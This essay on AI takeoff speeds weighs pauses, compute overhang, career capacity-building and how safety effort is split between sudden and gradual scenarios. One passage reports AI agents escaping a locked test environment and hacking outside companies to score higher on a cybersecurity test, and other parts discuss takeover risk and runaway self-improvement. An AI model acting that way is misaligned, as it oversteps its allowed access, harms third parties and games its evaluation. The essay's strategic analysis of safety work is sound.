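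The policy's advantage depends on the gap between g and s. If someone fears a gradual takeoff almost as much as a sudden one and puts g at 30%, lowering p by one point adds only 0.1 percentage points, half as much as the technical project. Technical researchers also have to consider p when a safety method makes AI systems more capable, since they need to ask whether it makes a sudden jump more likely.

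### Brain-like AI and publicity

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave the example of AI modelled on the brain, which they expected to be much harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal design. That would make it a bad kind of AI to have in a fast takeoff, and some safety researchers had opposed it for that reason. But an AI that is hard to understand may also have trouble redesigning itself quickly, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that people should perhaps prefer brain-like AI, because a slow takeoff looked so much better to them.

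With the numbers above, suppose that choosing brain-like AI halves the chance of a sudden jump (p) to 5%, but also halves the chance of a good outcome if one happens (s) to 10%. The overall chance of a good outcome rises from 65% to 67%. However, an AI that people can't understand would also be a problem in a gradual takeoff. If this lowers the chance of a good outcome there (g) by just over two points, the gain disappears.

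It is also less clear now that an AI has to be easy to understand before it can improve quickly. People understand little of what happens inside today's language models, yet these models do a growing share of the research that improves them. They write code and run experiments, as human researchers do, which doesn't require understanding their own workings. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm will cause a sudden jump, encouraging brain-like AI would raise p, and the same reasoning would count against it.

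In 2014 the safety community paid a great deal of attention to recursive self-improvement. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this was sensible because it alerted people to the danger of a fast takeoff, but they also warned that publicity about the method's power might encourage people to build self-improving systems.

By 2026 the leading AI companies were already pursuing self-improving AI and needed no such encouragement. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how self-improving AI could do enormous good in science and healthcare but might also increase the risk of people losing control. Another warning reveals little to these companies, and it may alert everyone else to the danger. But governments also learn from it how much they could win. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower progress, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI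 wins", according to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Starting sooner to use up computing power

Some people think building advanced AI sooner would make a sudden jump less likely. If chips become cheaper and more plentiful while developers hold back, the first developer to resume can train a much larger system in one step. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the overhang as a reason to think the safest path combines an early start with a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the best case for this argument that two outsiders could make, though they do not fully accept it.

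The argument has four premises: a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a sudden one; starting early makes a slow one more likely; time during the takeoff is worth more than the time lost before it; and people can get through such a takeoff safely, for example by using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

The case for the second premise rests on coordination as well as computing power. The two outsiders thought coordination would be easier while the leading developers were a handful of Western companies, most of which took AI risk seriously. That advantage has since shrunk. By November 2026, Amodei was writing that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

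Whether a pause is worthwhile depends heavily on the third premise. One reader guessed that better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally to progress. On that guess, a six-month pause that stops only algorithmic progress would later shorten takeoff by about three months, because hardware would keep improving. The pause would be worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as a month before it. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, because the field had seemed stuck until researchers had capable language models to study. At that ratio, the pause would do more harm than good.

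But hardware progress isn't fixed. Chip manufacture depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, and the same reader pointed out that just a few of those countries could slow it down. A pause that also covered chips would leave much less unused capacity. An early start can also increase the supply of chips, since investors pay for more data centres when products succeed.

Starting later has advantages too. It gives people working on these problems more time to build up resources and improve their understanding before the critical period, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out.

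Another reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The reader saw the choice as whether companies should accelerate, and imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, unused computing power matters a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, acceleration gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the guess that acceleration makes survival ten times as likely in the second world.

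The argument also applies only to jumps that need a lot of computing power. If Byrnes is right that one consumer graphics card could train a brain-like AI, the necessary hardware is already widely available, and training larger language models won't use it up.

### The pauses and calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, a security failure made slowing AI development a practical question. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself.

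A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The letter did not demand an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments must lay the groundwork in advance, or they will be unable to coordinate when they need to. Such tools could therefore lower the chance of a sudden jump later, even if nobody uses them yet.

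Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and called for slower progress now. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because studying alignment on the models of that time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can teach researchers much more. He believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to advance alignment.

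Amodei's reasoning resembles the third premise of the argument for starting sooner. If time is most valuable when researchers have powerful systems to study, someone who opposed a pause in 2023 can consistently support slower progress now that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model gains its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had also moved dozens of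 engineers from capability work to safety and related teams, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

### Whether a pause stores up a larger step

A six-week delay is unlikely to lead to a large jump afterwards. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, six weeks of continued research would make them about 14% more efficient. Two years of research would make them nine times as efficient, and developers would also have more chips by then. A long pause that stops only large training runs could therefore end in a much larger jump. A short pause could too if AI had already made research ten times as fast, because six weeks would then bring more than a year's progress at the old pace.

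Even a pause that makes a sudden jump somewhat more likely can be worthwhile if people use the time well. In the earlier illustration, safety work that adds one percentage point to both s and g makes up for an increase in p from 10% to 12%.

How a pause affects the odds of a single-system jump also depends on who pauses. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead of its closest rival. If only the leader stops for six weeks, its lead shrinks to about two and a half months and it is less likely to outgrow everyone else, whereas if only the rival stops, the lead grows to almost five and a half months. A leader that pauses may also fall behind a less careful company. Anthropic warned in a post, quoted by Olson and Schechner of *The Wall Street Journal*, that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

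Amodei's proposed speed limit targets runaway feedback more directly. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. He also wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at all frontier companies. If each generation of AI takes six months to build, a 14-day wait makes the cycle only about 8% longer, but if feedback had shortened the cycle to a week, the same wait would triple it. With a 60-day wait, ten of these one-week generations would take about 22 months instead of ten weeks.

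The limit would therefore slow development most when the danger of a sudden jump was greatest, and little progress would build up during the wait if each improvement depended on using the latest model. But older models could keep doing research during that time, which would weaken the effect. The limit also would not prevent a new kind of AI from becoming superintelligent in a single training run.

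Holding back products would be less useful. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This could prevent some misuse, but a company could still use the unreleased model to build its successor. Everyone else would have less warning and face a larger step when the company released something.

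Outsiders would also have to know that a company had really slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, since Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. If a company secretly continued during a wider pause, the pause could increase the chance of a single winner.

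Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this in September, but in early December Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they were not providing everything they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested capping how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and raising the cap as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it could handle the risks at one level before moving to the next, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, in UA.News' Chinese edition. Unlike a pause of fixed length, this could keep each step small even after a long delay. Companies would need a reliable way to predict a model's capability before training it. OpenAI proposed measuring how accurately a model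 predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that results are hard to compare because laboratories calculate this differently.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to slow down could be accused of forming a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law could remove that legal risk and bind companies that would never volunteer, but in early December 2026 Anthropic's 14-day wait was still self-imposed.

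## Building skills and reputation first

Anyone who wants to slow AI development needs influence over companies or governments, and most researchers have very little. Researchers could spend the next few years gaining influence and skills, then decide how to use them once the form of advanced AI is clearer. This seems to avoid betting on whether a sudden jump will happen.

In 2017, Tobias Baumann recommended something like this in *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR studies how to reduce suffering in the long run, which is also Baumann's main concern. He asked whether people should try to shape AI through technical research or by other means, such as policy work and spreading altruistic values.

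### When technical work is worthwhile

Baumann thought much depended on whether the central problem is controlling a single superintelligent agent. A hard takeoff makes that more likely, and people might lose influence so quickly that policy work would achieve little. But if superintelligence is instead spread across many systems, like an economy, there would be no single agent to control, and steering the technology might be as hard as steering industrialisation was. A single agent could still emerge later, but by then AI systems far more capable than people would be driving events. Baumann therefore thought people could hope to directly shape only the kind of advanced AI that arrives first.

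The value of technical work also depends on how much of it others will do anyway. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Baumann thought a soft takeoff might attract as much effort as climate change does. He also argued that customers or regulators will force companies to prevent failures of industrial AI, because those failures will be expensive or dangerous. He made exceptions for questions that would remain neglected, including some of his own questions about suffering, and for the possibility that safety methods stop working once AI passes some level of capability.

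A technical researcher also needs a fairly good idea of what advanced AI will look like. Someone might spend years on safeguards for an AI with explicitly written goals, only for companies to build AI without such goals. Uncertainty makes policy work harder too, but Baumann thought it harmed technical work more.

He leaned towards expecting a soft takeoff, a long wait for advanced AI and many systems rather than one, which made him mildly sceptical of research on controlling a single agent. But many experts disagreed with him, and he thought technical work had the side benefit of making AI researchers take safety more seriously. He concluded that one of the best responses to so much uncertainty may be to gain expertise and credibility among AI researchers, which he considered valuable whichever AI scenario one expects.

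*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises governments to build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress and forums for international coordination. It argues that these would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it is quite unlike today's AI.

Such capacity may well suit many kinds of AI, but building it is a bet that it will be ready in time. For example, an institute that opens in 2030 can't evaluate a system that takes off in 2029.

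### How long to wait

A simple rule shows how good that bet has to be. Let g be the yearly growth in a person's or group's capacity, and h the chance that the decisive moment comes this year. The decisive moment is the point after which the capacity no longer helps. Someone who could do 100 units of work now could do 100(1 + g) units next year, but only if the decisive moment hasn't come. Waiting a year pays on average only if:

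(1 + g)(1 − h) > 1

This means h must be below g / (1 + g). With growth of 10% a year, waiting is better if the chance is below about 9%. With 20% growth the limit is about 17%, and with 25% it is 20%.

The same limit applies to a person who gives up a year's work to become permanently more productive, if the chance stays the same every year. At 10% a year, they can expect nine more years of useful work after the current one. A year of training has to make each of those years at least a ninth more productive to make up for the lost year of work.

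These growth rates are realistic for groups. The effective altruism community, to which many safety researchers belong, has grown by 10 to 25% a year, according to Forethought. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimated that the number of people grew by 21% a year at technical safety organisations and by about 30% at those working on policy, governance and advocacy. He counted roughly 600 people at the technical organisations and 500 at the others. An academic researcher objected that this count misses many people whose employers don't call themselves safety organisations.

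But g includes only the growth that results from waiting. If a field of 600 people would reach 726 next year anyway, someone who spends the year recruiting adds only the people who would not otherwise have joined. Groups can also lose capacity. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord worked, closed in 2024, so any reputation that belonged to the institute rather than its staff was lost without any sudden jump in AI capability.

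The rule also assumes constant returns, so that a unit of work is worth the same whether the decisive moment comes this year or later. The argument for preparing for a sudden jump rejects that assumption, because an early jump would find very little work done. Suppose a unit is worth r times as much if the moment comes this year. Waiting then gains g units if the moment comes later, but loses one unit, worth r times as much, if it comes now. It pays only if:

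g(1 − h) > rh

When r = 1, this is the original rule. In the earlier example, a unit of work did about 22 times as much good in a sudden jump as in a gradual takeoff. The table shows how much such a difference lowers the limit on h.

| Yearly growth in capacity | Limit with constant returns | Limit if work is worth twice as much this year | Limit if it is worth 22 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
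| 10% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 20.0% | 11.1% | 1.1% |

The invented probabilities used earlier put the chance of a sudden jump with one winner at a little over 7%, or about 0.7% a year over ten years. Someone who worries only about that event and assumes constant returns could keep building capacity for years. If work is worth 22 times as much in an early jump, waiting is still better if capacity grows 20% a year, but no longer if it grows 10%.

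Other events that might count as decisive seem much closer. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview that several forecasters he trusts had put the chance of AI automating AI research that year at around 10%. Clark's forecast of 60% by the end of 2028 works out at about 29% a year, which is above every limit in the table. However, automated research would not necessarily make a person's skills useless. A safety researcher already inside a leading company might do their most important work in the months after automation begins, though a student still two years from a first job might miss those months.

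### Doing the research or influencing those who do it

The kind of capacity worth building also depends on the speed of takeoff. Buck Shlegeris, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that in a fast takeoff the danger would never look much more obvious than it does now. The people who already worry about it would therefore do most of the alignment research that ever happens. They would need research skill, computing power and enough money to start work immediately.

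In a slow takeoff, companies will do a great deal of work on faults in the systems they sell. Shlegeris described today's researchers as being in a "weird collaboration across time" with later researchers, who will be more numerous but may be less cautious or plan less far ahead. Today's researchers should therefore try to predict which problems industry will neglect. This requires judgement about people as well as machines, because it depends on who will notice each problem and when.

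For this reason, Shlegeris had changed his mind about some methods, such as having AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers. He had thought only people preoccupied with alignment would come up with such methods. He came to expect companies to try the simple versions anyway, because people who already use AI to answer questions will naturally use it to check a new system. On this view, the early researchers' main contribution was to work out how far the methods could go.

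Reputation matters a great deal in a gradual takeoff because a researcher who correctly predicts that companies will neglect some danger still has to persuade them to work on it. That can take years; geologists, for example, took decades to accept that continents move.

The contrast was probably too sharp even in 2022. One of his readers objected that people with no particular concern about human extinction were already doing most alignment research, by most reasonable definitions. By late 2026, Anthropic alone was moving well over a hundred people into safety and related teams. If a jump came now, people like these would do much of the last-minute work, with little time to judge advice from strangers. So a reputation inside the leading companies could matter even in a takeoff lasting weeks, if the researcher had already earned it.

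### Eccentric or prescient

Working on an unlikely scenario can help or harm a reputation. A government department may hesitate to hire someone known for predicting that one machine will take over the world in a week. People who name a year for the jump take a particular risk, because critics will remember the prediction if the year passes without one. If they turn out to be right, though, they may be among the few people others want to consult.

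As an invented example, suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of being proved right, which would multiply her influence by five, and a 90% chance of looking eccentric, which would reduce it by a fifth. On average, her influence rises by 22%. But if the jump itself proves her right, the extra influence comes too late to use, and until then she looks eccentric and has a fifth less influence. If that happens in half of the cases where she is right, her average gain falls to about 1%.

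Specialists in a truly sudden jump therefore have a reputational problem that other early warners don't. They look eccentric until the jump happens, and by then it may be too late to act on their warnings. People who worry about runaway feedback have less of this problem, because others can watch AI take over more and more of the research. In 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic put their names to a paper about intelligence explosions, so that worry no longer marks anyone as an outsider. Byrnes's prediction of a jump from brain-like AI has had no such support.

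The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, did research suited to a sudden capability jump. Baumann noted that its models tended to treat advanced AI as a single agent. McAleese lists MIRI's technical group of about ten people as closing in 2024, and then lists MIRI as an advocacy organisation with about five. This suggests that a reputation built on unusual technical work can survive a change of direction, although staff numbers don't show whether anyone in government listens.

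A researcher can also limit the damage by choosing work that people value for other reasons. For example, someone who fears runaway feedback might study how to detect deception in language models. A colleague who thinks runaway feedback is nonsense can still use the results, since deception is a problem in ordinary products too. That kind of work can build a researcher's reputation even among people who disagree with them about runaway feedback.

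### People who moved early and late

In 2015 or 2016, 80,000 Hours told its readers that it was a good time to work on AI. OpenAI had just started, Bostrom's book was recent, and DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. According to Todd, people who followed the advice now often hold senior positions at non-profits, in safety research teams and in governments.

Todd himself kept building the effective altruism community. That suited his skills, brought in more people, and kept options open, because members could later move to whichever problem proved most pressing. As he came to expect advanced AI sooner, he began working on it directly, and he now almost wishes he had followed his organisation's advice at the time. Meanwhile, people who had moved into AI early were gaining experience and seniority.

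His account leaves out people who moved early and didn't succeed, so it may make moving early look like a better choice than it was. The early movers were also betting that AI would matter, which is a much broader bet than one on a sudden jump in one system.

General skills can transfer well when there is time. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy and then worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team in Britain. She then moved into AI ethics and policy and eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. She had not planned her career around AI, but each job gave her something she could use in the next. Someone starting the same path today would need several years to reach a comparable position.

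### Learning by doing the work

If a job teaches as much as a course would, building capacity doesn't conflict with using it. The rule adapts easily to a job that produces something useful while making a person permanently more productive. Only the growth in productivity beyond what the job would provide then counts in favour of full-time training. If h is 10%, training has to raise later productivity by at least 11 percentage points more than the job would. For example, if the job raises it by 15%, training has to raise it by more than 26%.

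A six-year doctorate is a hard case. If the decisive moment has a 10% chance of coming each year, there is only a 53% chance that the doctorate will end before it comes. If the student did nothing useful in the meantime, the doctorate would have to make them almost twice as productive to be worthwhile. At 29% a year, they would have to be almost eight times as productive. But many doctoral students do original research from the second or third year, and a student whose thesis is on a safety problem is already doing direct work.

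Recent career advice favours learning on the job. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* recommends that people with some experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. It recommends this because a job lets them contribute soon and also advance in the field. It suggests that people at the start of their careers look for an entry-level job or fellowship where they can learn quickly.

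In the interview, Todd described a route into the field that can take about three months. A newcomer takes a short course, works out which roles might suit them and asks people at the organisations they like what they should do next. They then apply widely and spend any spare time on a project they can show to employers, such as software or a series of articles. Fellowships can add three months to two years of training. Organisations also need managers, accountants and lawyers, whose existing skills may be useful from their first week.

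Working at METR is an example of direct work that also builds a person's reputation. METR has become a leading source of measurements of how close AI is to automating research, and companies and forecasters use its results. Todd reported that METR had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. Someone who joined to work on one of the others would learn to run evaluations and soon have results to show.

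People still have to choose between building skills first and starting on the problem directly when few employers recognise the work and few people can teach it. McAleese's list of about 70 technical groups has one entry for brain-like AI, Byrnes, who works alone. Three active groups with about eight people in total work on the theory of agents, while more than a hundred people work on interpretability. Someone who expects the jump to come from a new kind of AI may do the most good in one of these small areas, but would have fewer mentors and fewer jobs to move on to. A year in interpretability first might teach them how to do research and introduce them to people who could later use their results, but it would leave them a year less for the neglected problem.

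### Who can afford to wait

Todd plans around three scenarios: AI automates its own research within a couple of years, it does so in the early 2030s, or progress stalls for decades. These scenarios concern when advanced AI arrives rather than how suddenly one system pulls ahead, but an early arrival would affect someone still in training in a similar way to a sudden jump.

Todd wrote that some people argue for acting as if the shortest scenario were certain, because each person's work would count most there, as it would in a sudden jump. If that scenario doesn't happen, they can make new plans. But he also wrote that a new student may not be able to do much by 2029, whereas someone with ten years' experience in government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a recent graduate. He concluded that people should generally aim for a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario, around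 the point where growth in their own ability no longer makes up for the falling value of each contribution.

His figures imply rapid growth: about 26% a year for a tenfold increase over ten years, and about 58% for a hundredfold increase. With constant returns, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of the decisive moment stayed below about 21% in the first case or 37% in the second. But few people grow that fast throughout a decade, and promotions don't arrive evenly. A junior official may have almost no influence for eight years and a great deal in the ninth, so a jump in the seventh year would eliminate nearly all the benefit.

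By the same reasoning, established people have little reason to wait. A head of research whose skills improve by 3% a year should stop preparing once h is above about 3%, even with constant returns. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney likewise advises people in AI companies and important government posts to focus more on very early arrival, and high-school students to focus more on later arrival, even if both groups agree about the probabilities.

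Many newcomers won't get to choose, because each safety job attracts many applicants. Todd suggests that people who get no offers spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, such as in a start-up or government, and then try again.

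## Dividing effort between scenarios

Hanson's rule that effort should follow probability still allows small groups to study the sudden jump. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he also wrote that he understood why people like Yudkowsky concentrate on a scenario they fervently believe in. He was puzzled by the many experts who reject Yudkowsky's extreme scenario but still treat early work on AI risk as urgent.

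Hanson's rule doesn't specify whether today's budget or the total over time should match the probability. In the worked example, with a 10% chance of a sudden jump, dividing today's budget by probability gives the sudden case one of ten units. Later work brings the totals to 6 units for a sudden jump and 109 for a gradual takeoff, a ratio of about 1 to 18. The totals would match the odds of 1 to 9 only if the sudden case got 6.5 of today's ten units, or 65%. With logarithmic returns, Hanson's rule therefore applies to all the work each scenario will ever receive, rather than to this year's spending alone.

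Even the corrected rule assumes that value grows with the logarithm of effort. If value grows with the square root of effort instead, the ratio of the best totals is the odds squared, or 1 to 81. Someone who allocates effort by marginal value only has to estimate where the next unit would do more good, and doesn't need a fixed ratio.

### Four rules on the same numbers

People also defend two rules that depend less on probability. One is to prepare for the worst case, however unlikely it is. The other is to give every credible view of the future a share of the budget. The table applies all four rules to the worked example. The last column shows how much each split gains over spending nothing on the sudden case, as a percentage of the gain from the best split.

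| Rule | Units for the sudden case | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Follow probability in today's budget | 1 | 35% |
| Follow marginal value | 6.5 | 100% |
| Prepare for the worst case | 10 | 85% |
| Give each scenario an equal share | 5 | 96% |

The worst-case rule assigns all effort to the sudden jump because total work there can never exceed 15 units, while the gradual case will have at least 100. An equal split achieves nearly as much as the best one, so a field with similar numbers would lose little by dividing its effort crudely.

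If the probability of a sudden jump is 3% rather than 10%, the best split gives that case nothing. Compared with putting no effort into the jump, an equal split does almost as much harm at 3% as it does good at 10%. At 3%, the worst-case rule does more than twice as much harm as the equal split.

In this model, uncertainty about the probability of a sudden jump is not by itself a reason to hedge. A field that thinks the chance is equally likely to be 3% or 17% should divide its effort as it would at 10%, because the expected value of any split depends only on the average probability. The uncertainty does matter if the field can learn more before committing its effort. It would put nothing into the sudden case at 3% and everything at 17%, so finding out which figure is right could be worth a delay.

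### Hedging against the worst case

Cotton-Barratt and Ord called their advice a hedge, but they based it on marginal value. Under a pure worst-case rule, the field would spend all ten units on the sudden jump even at a probability of 1%, although the loss in the gradual case would then be more than eight times the gain in the sudden one. It is also hard to settle on a worst case, because someone can nearly always describe a worse scenario.

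Investors have a good reason to hedge, since losing all their money hurts them more than doubling it helps. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that philanthropists don't share this reason. A funder whose grants all fail has done no good, but it doesn't suffer a further loss comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. Funders can therefore accept a high risk of failure for a chance of doing a great deal of good.

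Nobody could recover from human extinction, but that alone is no reason to split effort between the scenarios, because the total chance of extinction already includes every route to it. Suppose that working only on the gradual scenario would lower that total by 2 percentage points, and an even split would lower it by 1.5. The even split covers both scenarios, but people are more likely to die under it. Diversifying makes them safer only if the next unit of work achieves more in the neglected scenario.

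### A share for each credible worldview

Karnofsky did want his organisation to diversify, for other reasons. He used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. His example compares malaria prevention with campaigns to free hens from cages. By the estimates he used, a year of human life cost about $100 to save, and the equivalent of a year of a hen's life cost about one cent. The comparison also depends on how much hens matter, which no study of costs can settle. Someone who values the two equally should think the hen campaigns 10,000 times better, while someone who thinks hens don't matter should think the campaigns worthless.

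He recommended dividing money among worldviews when several are highly plausible and each has strongly diminishing returns. He guessed that once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. If one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, an equal budget for each produces 5 units of good from the best and 1 from each of the other nine, or 14 in all. Putting everything into the best one produces 10, because ten times the money only doubles its 5 units.

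If that guess described the whole curve in the worked example, returns would diminish more slowly than under the logarithm. At a probability of 10%, the best ratio of totals would be about 1 to 23. The ratio is already 1 to 22 without any early work on the sudden case, so that case would get none. Karnofsky meant his figure for one funder's budget, not for a whole field over decades, but it shows that diminishing returns alone aren't enough to justify preparing for an unlikely scenario.

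Another of his reasons is fairness. He imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would support everyone's favourite causes until returns fell sharply. By his rough numbers, the rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and everyone else would gain far more. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, combined such agreements with how credible each worldview is and how much is at stake if it is right.

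Coefficient Giving's current explanation, *Worldview Diversification*, relies mainly on the philosophical argument that people who disagree about whose welfare counts may have no common scale for comparing their aims. The organisation therefore generally sets each worldview's share of funding by how credible it finds that worldview. It admits that this fails to do the most good by any single standard.

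The philosophical argument is much weaker for a choice between takeoff scenarios. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what will happen, and they could measure most of the work on either scenario by how much it raises the chance of a good outcome. Values also matter, though less. Tomasik's concern with suffering, for example, might lead him to judge a world with a single dominant AI differently than someone who cares most about human freedom would. But a scenario's low probability is still a reason to put less effort into it, even if we call the scenario a worldview.

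The shares also depend on how people divide the possibilities. With two scenarios and equal shares, the sudden jump gets five of the ten units. If someone splits gradual takeoff into versions lasting three, ten and thirty years, the jump gets only 2.5, although nobody has learned anything new. Weighting the shares by credibility avoids this problem, but the rule is then nearly the same as following probability, and it has the same need to count later work.

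Karnofsky's practical reasons for diversifying apply better here. A funder that already knows the few people working on an unlikely scenario can expand quickly if the evidence changes. He found a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on a cause, with one to three others informed enough to give feedback, and expected further staff to add much less. A team that small would be a cheap way for a large funder to keep watch on brain-like AI. He did not think diversification made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest.

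### What success is worth at different dates

Most comparisons of leverage are about where work reduces risk the most. In a note of 22 January 2026, the research organisation Forethought also considered how good the future would be if the work succeeded. It compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The comparison left out how probable each date was.

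The note separates work that prevents an AI takeover from work that improves the future if no takeover happens. The first is worth the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover, and the second is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If that chance is low, better institutions for the world after takeoff have little expected value, because people will probably never get to use them.

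To estimate the value of a future without takeover, two of the authors each guessed four probabilities and multiplied them. For 2035, one of them gave an 80% chance of avoiding a future in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, and a 96% chance of avoiding other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics. He or she also gave a 65% chance that enough people with good values would hold power, and a 55% chance that they would avoid locking in bad ideas or failing to bargain with others. The product is about 0.27, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future. The same calculation for 2027 gives 0.21, so by these estimates preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027.

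The other author was far more pessimistic about good values and got 0.068 for 2035 and 0.044 for 2027, a ratio of 1.54. Their estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of four or five, but they disagree only slightly about how the dates compare. Both rated 2035 above 2045, by a factor of 1.93 in the first author's figures and 1.58 in the second's. The first author's published probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than the 0.14 in the note, which would lower the 1.93 to about 1.75.

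A 2027 arrival leaves institutions little time to respond, and a handful of people might seize power. A 2045 arrival allows more time, but the authors thought China would be about as likely as the United States to be leading by then, and they expected a Chinese lead to make extreme concentration of power more likely.

According to these figures, someone should focus on a 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% or 54% more in it than in a 2035 scenario. Forethought suggested that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start immediately might well meet this condition, which would make earlier scenarios the most valuable for them to work on. Funders should probably focus closer to 2035, because there are too few trained people to hire for anyone to usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Forethought tentatively advised people working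 to improve the future after takeoff to plan for dates around 2045, when a takeover seemed less likely.

How to divide effort also depends on growth. If the effective altruism community kept growing at its historical rate of 10 to 25% a year, it would be between two and six times as large after eight years. But governments and other donors would also have had time to notice the problem, so there might be less left for each extra person to do.

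The authors had limited confidence in their numbers. They called several of them "illegible guesses" and wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the highest value on the earliest date. They had initially expected later dates to look better throughout, but changed their minds after considering China's possible lead. They thought the most important lesson was simply to take the value of success into account.

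The note compares arrival dates, not takeoff speeds, but early arrival and fast takeoff probably go together. Software can improve faster than chip factories can expand, and AI will probably automate software research first, so an early explosion is likely to be fast. If each improvement is difficult, advanced AI will arrive later and then improve more slowly. But Byrnes's brain-like algorithm could arrive suddenly in 2045, and several companies could automate AI research in 2027 without any of them pulling ahead.

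If the ratios did apply to takeoff speed, success in a sudden jump would be worth less by a factor of 1.29 or 1.54, and the sudden case in the worked example would get 4.1 or 2.7 units instead of 6.5. It would still get more than a share proportional to its probability. Changing the amount of later work or discounting early research has a larger effect on the split.

### One researcher and a whole field

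Forethought gives researchers and funders different advice because they can do different things. Similarly, a field can prepare for several scenarios even if each of its members prepares for only one. Suppose one researcher can produce either three units a year of work on a sudden jump or one unit on a gradual takeoff, while a colleague can produce one unit on a sudden jump or three on a gradual takeoff. If both split their time evenly, together they produce two units of each kind. If each specialises, they produce three of each, which is 50% more work with the same balance.

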